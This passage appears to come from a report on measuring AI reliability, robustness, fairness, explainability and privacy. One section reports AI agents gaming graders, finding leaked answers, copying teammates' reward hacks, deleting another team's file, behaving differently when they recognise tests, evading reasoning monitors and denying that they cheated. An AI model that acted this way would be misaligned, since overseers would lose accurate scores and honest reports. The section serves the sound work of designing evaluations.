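An agent can do well on one test and badly on another. An agent that looks for fixed phrases could give the same result on every run and still fail on every reworded letter. Another could handle any wording but book a patient twice after losing its connection, because it doesn't check whether the first booking went through. A resilience test therefore has to check the final state of the database.

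NIST's definition of reliability refers to performance without failure over a given time, so the workload matters too. If the agent gets 99 per cent of letters right and handles 200 a day, it has about a 13 per cent chance of getting through a day without an error, assuming the errors are independent.

To test generalisability, developers with data from five hospitals can train on four and test on the fifth, repeating this until each hospital has been left out once. If the success rates are 88, 85, 84, 79 and 64 per cent, the average is 80, but the rate at a sixth hospital could easily be far lower. Thousands more letters from the same five hospitals would do little to reduce this uncertainty. Developers can similarly test on a later period by training on letters up to 2025 and testing on those from 2026. For systems that keep learning from new data, Adel and colleagues suggest regression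 tests, which rerun earlier test cases on the changed system.

### Two agents with 90 per cent accuracy

Suppose agent A has a 90 per cent chance of success on every letter, while agent B always succeeds on 90 per cent of the letters and always fails on the rest. Both have a mean accuracy of 90 per cent. If p_t is the probability of success on task t, the probability of completing a task on all of k independent runs, averaged over T tasks, is

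(1/T) Σ p_t^k

For five runs, this is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, for agent A and 0.90 for agent B.

Developers sometimes report the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, known as pass@k. With five runs, pass@k is 0.99999 for A and still 0.90 for B, which reverses the ranking. Pass@k is appropriate when someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, as a programmer might, but a system handling a patient's appointment usually gets one attempt.

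The two agents also differ in the within-question and between-question variances that determine a benchmark's margin of error. These variances add up to 0.09 for each agent, but all of A's variance is within questions and all of B's is between questions. Running each question only once cannot reveal this difference.

Agent B is easier to manage if its failures have something in common, such as handwritten notes, because the hospital can send those letters to a clerk. If the failures have no visible pattern but are easy to detect afterwards, A may be better, because it has a 99 per cent chance of completing a task within two attempts, while B will fail the same tasks each time they are rerun.

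### Noise, attacks and proofs

A claim that a mammogram-reading system is robust could rest on its average accuracy on noisy images, its accuracy on images that an attacker has altered, or a proof that no change within a stated range can alter its answer. These can give very different results, for example in a simple model that multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02, adds up the results and flags the image if the total is above a cut-off. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and no pixel may change by more than 0.01.

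If the changes are random, most of them cancel out. With every change in the range equally likely, the standard deviation of the total change is

0.02 × (0.01/√3) × √10,000 ≈ 0.012

An attacker who knows the weights can make every change push the total in the same direction, shifting it by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2.0, about 170 times as much. An image whose total is 1 above the cut-off is practically safe from noise but not from an attack. If the total is 3 above the cut-off, this calculation proves that no permitted change can bring it below.

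Neural networks are harder to analyse because each pixel's effect depends on the other pixels. Proof software typically calculates the range of values that each layer could produce. These ranges are usually too wide, so the software fails to prove that many safe images are safe. Attack software has the opposite weakness, since it can miss harmful changes.

Testers can use attacks and proofs together. Suppose a system reads 90 of 100 images correctly, an attack changes 25 of those answers, and the software proves that 50 of them cannot change. For these images and this range of changes, accuracy under the worst possible attack is between 50 and 65 per cent. A better attack could lower the upper figure, and a better proof could raise the lower one. Average accuracy under noise is a poor guide to either figure, but it is the relevant measure for a hospital whose main problem is noise from an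 old scanner.

The proof covers only its stated range. Blurring an image or using a different scanner can change pixels by much more than 0.01, so a system with a proved bound may still generalise badly.

No comparable proof can cover every way of wording a request, so testers of language models rely largely on attacks, and the results depend on the attackers. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people try to get past AI models' safeguards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, shows 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8 per cent. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants had any success, although participants made more than 1,200 attempts each on average. The chance of success evidently varied greatly between attackers, so 2.8 per cent would be a poor estimate of the risk from a skilled one.

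### A study of 15 models

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents based on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The team, at Princeton University, uses "reliability" as the name for a whole group of properties. It divides them into four dimensions, based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with twelve metrics:

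| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and use of resources across repeated runs |
| Robustness | Technical faults, changes in data formats and tools, and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how serious the violations are |

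The metric for outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂_t − 1)²

where p̂_t is the share of successful runs on task t. With very many runs, agent A from the earlier example would score 0.64 and agent B would score 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the metric is informative only alongside accuracy. With five runs per task, as in the study, chance variation in p̂_t raises the score. Agent A would average about 0.71, and an agent with a 50 per cent chance on every task would average 0.20 instead of 0.

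Each robustness metric divides accuracy under changed conditions by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. An agent that succeeds on only 40 per cent of tasks in both conditions therefore gets a perfect score. The hospitals avoided this problem in their definition of robustness. The metric for technical faults is close to resilience but omits recovery time.

To measure predictability, the team asked each agent to state its confidence after finishing a task. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An agent can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly, like the model that gives every woman the same probability of breast cancer. The Brier score, based on the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, reflects both calibration and discrimination.

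Rabanser and colleagues used the 165 tasks of GAIA and 26 of the 50 simulated airline customer service tasks in τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. They ran every task five times, had a language model write five rewordings of each, and introduced faults with a probability of 20 per cent. Where possible, they also turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words, but the runs still differed, for reasons that can include rounding and the load on the provider's servers.

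Over the 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents tended to choose similar types of action on each run but in a different order. Most handled faults and changed formats well, but rewording the instructions made some much less accurate. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task.

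The newest models were, however, better calibrated and broke fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

The small overall gain partly reflects how the team calculated the score, as an average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, so those had little room to rise. The predictability score, by contrast, tends to rise with accuracy. For a calibrated agent that states the same confidence every time, it is 0.75 at 50 per cent accuracy and 0.91 at 90 per cent. The low outcome consistency is stronger evidence, because using only five runs makes that metric too high.

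Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because averaging could hide rare disasters. But their safety score has a similar weakness, because it multiplies the frequency of violations by their average severity and subtracts the result from one. An agent scores 0.99 whether it commits minor violations (severity 0.25) in 4 per cent of tasks or the most serious kind (severity 1) in 1 per cent. A language model judged the violations, which adds another source of error. The team also acknowledges using only two benchmarks and one set of supporting software for each.

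Reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy because current models are far from always right on realistic tasks. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right would also be reliable, and that consistency is not always desirable, for example in a brainstorming tool.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (March 2026) asks NIST to make reliability a separate evaluation objective alongside capability. NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks for language models presents the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They also want testers to report how much results vary on each task, what the worst outcomes were, and whether a person will check the agent's work. In their view, 90 per cent accuracy may be enough for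 an assistant but not for an agent that acts alone.

### When an agent games the score or recognises the test

All these tests make two unsafe assumptions, that a high score comes from doing the task and that the agent would behave the same way outside the test. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report what CAISI found when it searched the records of its past tests. They define cheating by its effect on validity: the agent exploits a difference between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers implemented it. One form is solution contamination, in which the agent finds information that reveals the answer, for example online. Another is grader gaming, in which it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring.

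Cheating produced at least 0.3 per cent of results on each of two public benchmarks and at least 4.8 per cent on an internal cybersecurity benchmark. An error of 4.8 points would exceed many models' lead over their nearest competitor. It would also distort comparisons, because some models cheat much more than others.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports how often 20 models cheated in a test by Gray Swan. The test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, the highest rate.

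An AI agent's cheating rate applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, and 34 per cent did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected it. A company that runs agents in teams therefore cannot rely on a rate measured for single agents.

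A model's recognition that it is being tested is harder to detect than cheating because it may leave no trace in the result. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5, a 2025 model, reasoned about how the task would be graded in 48 per cent of samples. Apollo Research could not rule out that the model behaved better in tests than in use. GPT-5 took fewer covert actions in scenarios where it more often showed awareness of being tested, but differences between the scenarios explained that pattern, so it does not prove that recognition changed the model's behaviour.

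The problem has grown with newer models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card of November 2026, the developer's report on the model's safety tests. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. The low rate may be genuine, but it would be stronger evidence if the model could not tell the test from ordinary work.

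A model can also appear to improve only because it recognises more tests. Suppose it follows the rules 99 per cent of the time when it recognises a test and 90 per cent of the time otherwise. If it recognises 60 per cent of the tests, it scores 95.4 per cent. If a new version recognises 90 per cent of them, the score rises to 98.1 per cent, although the model still follows the rules 90 per cent of the time in ordinary use. OpenAI similarly warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

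### What test designers can do

Designers can first look for cheating in the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends AI reviewers for this, because people cannot read every transcript and spot checks miss rare events. CAISI combines the judgements of several reviewing models, gives them the intended solution for comparison, and has people check what they flag. Asking the agent whether it cheated is less useful. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

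Testers then have to decide how to score the runs in which they find cheating. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, five of them by cheating. Its score is 68 per cent (65 out of 95) if testers discard those five runs, and 65 per cent if they count them as failures. CAISI suggests discarding the runs when cheating is rare and automatically counting them as failures when it is common. Counting them as failures may underestimate the agent's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Testers could find out by closing the loophole and running the five tasks again, but this takes extra work.

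Test designers can close loopholes in advance by restricting internet access, preventing agents from editing the files used in scoring, or adding checks the agent cannot see. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline but allows some internet access in cybersecurity tests, where human experts would also look things up. Rules that are too strict would make the test less like real work, and the score would underestimate what the agent can do. Designers also need to state the rules clearly, or the score will partly measure how each model interprets ambiguous instructions. CAISI found that it had been running one coding benchmark with internet access while other testers ran it without, so the results were not strictly comparable.

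Another approach is to plant shortcuts in a test and use software to detect when a model takes them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for a set of programming and computer-administration tasks, so testers can count cheating without relying on a person or a language model to recognise it. The count covers only the planted shortcuts, and it will be too low if a model identifies them as traps and avoids them.

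Keeping test questions private, as Gray Swan does, makes it less likely that a model has seen them in training, but outsiders cannot check them for errors. Rabanser and colleagues prefer benchmarks that generate new variants of each task, for example with different field names or different faults. The variants make memorised answers less useful and also test robustness.

None of these measures stops a model from recognising a test. Designers can make tests more like ordinary work. They can also run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test. A difference in the results would show that the signs affect behaviour. If there is no difference, either the signs have no effect or the model recognised both versions as tests. Reading the model's reasoning may help to distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI warns that reasoning about grading and oversight may not remain visible. Once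 the system has users, testers can also compare the test results with records of ordinary use.

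## Measuring fairness, explainability and privacy

A system's overall success rate can hide large differences between groups of people. It also does not show why the system gave an answer or what its outputs reveal about the people in its training data. Testers study these matters as fairness, explainability and privacy, which NPL places in its socio-technical pillar. To measure fairness, they usually compare the system's answers with the true answer for each person. For explainability, researchers have built artificial data in which they know the right explanation. For privacy, they rely on a mathematical definition.

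### Error rates by group

To measure fairness, testers calculate a system's false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value separately for each group, such as men and women. If software predicts which people have a disease, its false positive rate is the share of healthy people it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of ill people it misses. Its predictive value is the share of flagged people who are ill.

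Levene and colleagues describe two other kinds of metric. Disparate treatment occurs when a system gives different answers about people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race. For example, a man and a woman with the same salary and address apply for a loan, and only the man gets it. A tester can check for this by changing the sex on an application and running the system again. Disparate impact occurs when a system's answers systematically disadvantage one group. If a lender's software approves 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, the ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.75, regardless of why the rates differ.

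A system can pass the first test and fail the second. If developers delete race from the data, changing an applicant's race cannot affect the output. But Adel and colleagues note that deep models can infer race with high precision from a person's neighbourhood and address.

A tester can compare a lender's approval rates across groups without knowing which applicants would have repaid. Measuring error rates requires knowing the actual outcomes, and the records of those may themselves be biased. For example, testers usually check software that predicts reoffending against arrest records, which don't show every crime. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they will catch more of its reoffenders, and the measured error rates will be wrong by different amounts for different groups.

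### The algorithm on the UK police database

Face recognition can be tested against a better reference, because testers can recruit volunteers and record who is in each photograph. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports such a test of version 5.5 of Cognitec's algorithm, which British police use to search the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police make about 25,000 such searches a month among some 19 million photographs of people in custody.

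An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera. The algorithm gives every photograph in the database a similarity score and returns the most similar ones, called candidates. If the police set a face-match threshold, the algorithm leaves out candidates that score below it.

NPL photographed 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. It added about 180,000 custody photographs of other people, in equal numbers from six groups defined by ethnicity and sex. In 3,513 searches the volunteer's photograph was in the database, so failing to return it counted as a false negative. In another 3,914 searches it was absent, so any candidate above the threshold counted as a false positive.

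With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. However, every search for someone who was not in the database then returned false candidates. A threshold of 0.9 eliminated the false positives but lost 8 per cent of the correct matches. The rates varied widely between groups:

| Group | False positives at 0.7 | False positives at 0.75 | False positives at 0.8 | Missed matches at 0.9 |
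|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 17.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| All volunteers | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 8.1% |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 narrows the gap between Black and white women from 57 to 10 percentage points, but it increases the ratio of Black women's rate to white women's from about 5 to about 100. The ratio at 0.8 is very uncertain, because the 0.1 per cent rate for white women probably represents a single search. The difference in points is much better established.

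NPL reports a standard error of 2.6 points for the 9.9 per cent rate among Black women, so the 95 per cent interval is roughly 5 to 15 per cent. The volunteers included 60 Black women, with about ten searches each. If all those searches had been independent, the standard error would have been only about 1.2 points, but searches for the same woman tend to give similar results.

NPL counts a system as equitable if results do not vary between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if it has no consequences for the people affected. The second criterion is weak because it is easier to meet with fewer volunteers. At a threshold of 0.85, for instance, the false positive rate was 1.2 per cent for Black women and zero for white women, a difference NPL judged not significant in its sample. As with language models, it would be safer to require the whole confidence interval for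 the difference between groups to lie within a set limit.

NPL also made many comparisons without adjusting for their number, which makes it more likely that at least one difference arose by chance. The ethnic differences in false positives (p < 0.001) would remain significant after any reasonable adjustment, but the difference between white and Black volunteers in missed matches (p = 0.033) might not.

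### From the laboratory to a police search

The Home Office says the algorithm finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches at the setting police use, provided that person is in the database. On NPL's photographs, the algorithm reaches that rate at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where false positives differ most between groups.

Police chiefs ordered a higher threshold to reduce the bias. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully opposed the change because it produced fewer potential suspects. According to a repost of the article on the website Briefly, the share of searches with a potential match fell from 56 to 14 per cent, and the police chiefs reversed the decision the following month.

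NPL's figures do not establish how many of the lost matches were correct. On its photographs, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 loses only about 2 per cent of correct matches. If the same were true of police images, most of the lost candidates would have been the wrong people. But NPL's photographs were mostly sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and a correct match from a blurred security video may score much lower. Someone would have to follow a sample of real searches to their outcome to find out how many of the lost matches were correct.

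The false positive rate also depends on the size of the database. If every comparison had the same small, independent chance of a false match, a database ten times as large would raise a false positive rate of 0.4 per cent to about 4 per cent, and a rate of 9.9 per cent to about 65 per cent. The police database has about 100 times as many photographs as NPL's. The real increase would probably be smaller than this model predicts, since some faces produce many false matches and others almost none. The mix of people in the police database also differs from NPL's six equal groups. NPL's percentages are good evidence that the algorithm's error rates differ between groups, but because of these differences in size and mix, they are not estimates of the error rates in police use.

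A false positive harms someone whose photograph is in the database, because that person may become a suspect. NPL therefore calculated which groups the false top candidates would come from at a threshold of 0.7. With equal numbers of searches for each group, 37 per cent were Black women and 4 per cent were white men. When NPL weighted the searches to match arrest figures, 9 per cent were Black women and 29 per cent were white men. NPL concludes that the mix of people police search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. But Black women make up only about 1 per cent of those arrests and white men 69 per cent, so Black women are still heavily over-represented among the false candidates.

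The Home Office points out that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every candidate, a step that NPL did not test. It asked the police inspectorate to examine the whole process, including whether the bias had affected anyone, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports the inspectors' November 2026 findings that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead requiring further enquiries, and that some users submitted blurred images or images with several faces. Human review may still remove many errors, but nobody has published an error rate for the algorithm and its reviewers together.

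### A replacement with no errors

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from the company Idemia for a new national service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same photographs. The highest score for a photograph of a different person was 3,051 and the lowest for a photograph of the same person was 3,981, so any threshold between them gave no errors in any group.

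This is a much better result, but zero errors in a sample does not mean a zero error rate. If testers see no errors in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. For Black women, that limit is 0.5 per cent if all their roughly 590 searches count as independent and 5 per cent if only the 60 women do. NPL also found the error-free range from these same volunteers' scores, so a fair test of a threshold such as 3,500 would need new people. Differences between groups reappear outside the range. At a threshold of 7,727, the algorithm missed 9.8 per cent of Black women and 4.7 per cent of Black men.

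Results also apply only to the version tested. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec's current version is 5.9 and that the company says its upgrades have greatly reduced bias. Police use other algorithms for live recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that NPL found no statistically significant differences between groups at two of the thresholds it considered. Essex Police, however, paused live recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

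### NIST's comparison of algorithms

NIST tests algorithms from many developers on much larger collections of photographs. In its 2019 study of demographic differences, NIST found that many algorithms, but not all, had much larger gaps between groups in false positives than in false negatives. It also found that the most equitable algorithms for searching a database were among the most accurate.

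The current successor is NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a public table last updated in March 2025. It covers one-to-one comparison, as when a border gate compares a traveller with a passport photograph. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match. It then measures the false match rate within each of 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. Both people in each comparison come from the same group, where false matches are most likely.

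False negatives and false positives have different causes. Poor lighting of dark skin, or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall person, can cause false negatives, so better photography may close the gap in false negatives between groups. False positive rates differ between groups even with excellent photographs, for example when developers trained the algorithm on too few faces from one group.

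NIST summarises the differences between groups in several ways, and the choice affects how large they look. Suppose three groups have false match rates of 1, 3 and 9 in 100,000. The worst rate is 9 times the best, 3 times the geometric mean (the cube root of the three rates' product) and about 2 times the ordinary average. The ratio of worst to best depends heavily on the best group, which may have had very few errors. The ratio of worst to either mean is steadier but makes the gap look smaller.

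Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, reports that with one algorithm at a single fixed threshold, the chance of a false match between two men aged 20 to 35 from the same region ranged from 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550, depending on the region. An operator who chose the threshold for its average error rate would therefore leave men from some regions about 15 times more likely than men from others to be falsely matched with an impostor.

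### Why fairness criteria conflict

A police officer with a list of candidates wants to know the predictive value, the share of such lists that include the right person. It depends on how often the person is in the database. Suppose the person is there in 200 of 1,000 searches. With NPL's rates at a threshold of 0.8, searches for Black women would produce about 199 lists that include the right person and 79 that contain only wrong people, a predictive value of 72 per cent. For white women it would be over 99 per cent. With the same algorithm, the figure for Black women would rise to about 98 per cent if the person were in the database in 800 of the searches.

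The share of people who really belong to the category a system predicts is called the base rate. When two groups have different base rates, they usually cannot have the same predictive value, false negative rate and false positive rate all at once. Adel and colleagues mention software that predicts whether released prisoners will reoffend, which produced many false positives among non-white people. The developer of COMPAS, the best-known program of this kind, replied that its scores had the same predictive value for Black and white defendants. Both sides could be right, as Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). If p is the base rate, PPV the predictive value and FNR the false negative rate, the false positive rate must be

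FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the predictive value is 0.8 and the false negative rate is 0.2 in both groups, while the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2. For 1,000 people in each group, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Missed | 100 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
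| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in group B. The developers could make the false positive rate 0.05 in both groups by improving the software for group A until it wrongly flagged only 25 people. The predictive value for group A would then be 400/425, or 0.94, so a flag would indicate a different likelihood of reoffending in each group. If they raised the cut-off for group A instead, the software would miss more of that group's reoffenders, and the false negative rates would differ.

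The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if the system makes no false positives, since the predictive value is then 1 and the false positive rate is 0 in every group. Idemia's error-free range is therefore valuable if it remains error-free on other photographs. Few predictions about people's future behaviour can come close to having no false positives. For these predictions, measurement can show how much a change that increases one kind of equality would reduce another, but someone still has to choose between them.

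### Saliency maps and the missing answer key

A saliency map is a common way to explain an image model's output. It scores each pixel's importance and usually shows the scores as colours over the image. Some methods score a pixel by calculating how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. LIME alters patches of the image and uses the weights of its simpler model as the scores. Someone must first choose the patches, which Levene and colleagues say is difficult without expert knowledge.

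Saliency maps are harder to check than accuracy because nobody has the correct importance values for the pixels in a real mammogram. A map that highlights the tumour can look convincing even if the model relied on something else. If a map highlights the edge of the image, the map may be wrong, or it may accurately show that the model relies on the wrong part of the image.

Germany's PTB has addressed this problem by making images in which researchers know which pixels carry information. Much of the work concerns suppressor variables, which help a model although they are unrelated to the answer. Suppose a tumour adds 1 to the brightness of pixel A, and glare from the scanner adds the same random amount to pixels A and B. If the glare adds 3, pixel A is 4 with a tumour and 3 without one, while pixel B is 3 in both cases. The model can detect every tumour by calculating A − B. Pixel B is unrelated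 to the tumour, but the model gives it as much weight as pixel A. A doctor who sees both pixels highlighted might look for disease in the wrong place.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, proposed as a minimum condition that a feature can count as important only if it is statistically associated with the answer. They created small artificial images that contained both informative pixels and suppressors, and trained models to sort the images into two classes. They tested LIME and other popular methods, including SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output backwards through a network. Most of the methods could not distinguish the informative pixels from the suppressors.

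Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2024) extended the test to harder problems in *XAI-TRIS*. They placed Tetris-like shapes on noisy backgrounds. In the simplest of four tasks, a model has to tell a T from an L in fixed positions. In another, the shapes can move and rotate. In a third, every image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match. Neither shape is informative alone, so a method that considers pixels one at a time will fail. Some backgrounds were smoothed noise, in which neighbouring pixels are correlated and can act as suppressors.

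The team trained three kinds of model, from a linear one to a convolutional neural network, which is designed for images. They scored each explanation partly by how many of its top-ranked pixels belonged to the shapes. If a shape covers 4 of 64 pixels, a random ranking gets about 6 per cent right. They also compared the methods with simple edge detectors, which outline objects without using the model. Popular explanation methods often did no better than random rankings or edge detectors, and often marked background pixels as important. Explanations could also differ greatly between models trained on the same task.

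These results depend partly on PTB's definition of importance. The definition suits a doctor who uses the map to locate disease, but a developer looking for faults might want to know that the model uses pixel B, and a map that highlights B is correct for that purpose. The comparison with edge detectors counts against the methods in both cases, since a good explanation of a model should give the user more information than a filter that doesn't use the model at all. Failure on such simple artificial images is a good reason to doubt that a method works on mammograms, although success would not prove that it does.

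### Whether people understand the explanation

A correct explanation may still be useless to the person reading it. Levene and colleagues describe three levels of testing for explanations. At the application level, an expert uses the explanation in real work, for example a radiologist using software that marks fractures in X-rays. Testers can compare the software's explanation with one from a human colleague. At the human level, people without special training do a simpler task, such as choosing the best of several explanations. At the functional level, testers replace human participants with a substitute measure, such as the depth of a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A shallower tree scores better, provided it stays accurate enough.

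These tests use human performance or preference as the reference, whereas PTB uses planted features, and the two can give different results. People may prefer an edge detector's neat outline of an organ to a scattered map that shows what the model used. A tree with three questions is easy to follow, but its depth does not show whether a patient understands the medical terms in those questions. A hospital therefore needs evidence that an explanation is correct and that its own staff or patients can use it. It must also decide what they should be able to do with the explanation, such as spot the model's mistakes.

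### Differential privacy and the meaning of epsilon

Levene and colleagues suggest scoring privacy by documentation, data security, management plans, anonymisation of personal information and compliance with data protection law. An auditor can check all of these, but the score would not measure how much a published statistic or a trained model reveals about one patient, which is what differential privacy limits.

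The idea is to add randomness so that the output would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let M be the randomised procedure that produces the output. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result, and a smaller value gives more privacy. Delta (δ) allows for a small probability that the limit fails, and it is zero in the simplest version.

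Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients with a rare disease, and an attacker knows the diagnosis of every patient except one. The exact count would reveal that person's diagnosis. The hospital can instead add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and a standard deviation of √2/ε for a count. If the attacker initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the patient is ill, the protection is:

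| ε | Most the probability of a result can be multiplied | Highest probability the attacker can reach | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 14 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 0.14 |

At ε = 10 the formal guarantee still holds, but it would allow an attacker to become almost certain whether a particular person's data was included. Repeated releases also weaken the guarantee, because an attacker can average out some of the noise. Ten counts released at ε = 0.5 each have a combined ε of up to 5. To train an AI model with differential privacy, developers usually limit how much each example can change the model at every step, add noise, and keep a running total of ε.

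Differential privacy's guarantee covers only what a person's own data adds to a study's results. If a study finds that smokers have a high risk of cancer, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those who took no part. The guarantee does not prevent such inferences, and a study that prevented them would be useless.

Epsilon comes from a proof, so it has no error bar in the usual sense, but testers can still check it by attacking the system. Suppose an attacker tries to tell who was in the training data, and correctly identifies 30 per cent of the people who were while wrongly naming 1 per cent of those who were not. If δ = 0 and sampling error is ignored, the true ε must be at least ln(0.30/0.01), or about 3.4. If the developer claimed an ε of 1, the proof or the software is wrong. As in robustness tests, a failed attack would not confirm the claim.

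### How a sound guarantee fails

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help organisations judge claims of differential privacy. It arranges the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid, with ε near the top, the algorithm and its implementation below, and security, access control and the way the organisation collects its data at the base. A weakness lower down can make a good value of ε meaningless.

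One common problem is the unit of privacy, meaning the person or data that the guarantee protects. A hospital might promise ε = 0.1 for each visit. For a patient with 50 visits, the guarantee weakens to ε = 50 × 0.1 = 5, which allows an attacker to go from 50 to 99.3 per cent certainty. The hospital's proof would be correct, but most patients would assume that the 0.1 covered all their visits together.

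Software can also leak private data when the mathematical proof is correct. The proof assumes that noise can take any value on a continuous scale, but computers store only a limited set of numbers. In a careless implementation, some outputs are possible with one dataset but not the other, so the last digits of a result can reveal the true count. The time a program takes to answer can also leak information. Testers therefore have to examine the formula, the code and how the code runs.

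In the most common arrangement, the hospital collects everyone's exact records and adds noise only to what it publishes. Someone who steals the original database gets the exact records, whatever the value of ε. The hospital can reduce that risk by adding noise to each record during collection, but the final result is then much noisier for the same level of privacy.

NIST's guidelines also warn that noise affects small groups most, which makes fairness harder to measure. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of false positives in each ethnic group at ε = 0.5, which gives the noise a standard deviation of 2.8. The noise adds only about 0.05 percentage points of uncertainty to the false positive rate in a group of 6,000 healthy people, but 4.7 points in a group of 60, enough to hide the difference between rates of 5 and 10 per cent. The hospital can combine several years of data, give outside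 testers controlled access to the exact records, or accept a higher ε for this one statistic.

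## Testing with people and combining results into one index

NPL measured the errors of the police's face recognition algorithm, but not those of the officers who check the possible matches it returns. Most laboratory tests of AI also measure a model on its own, but the outcome in practice depends as well on what people ask it and what they do with its answers.

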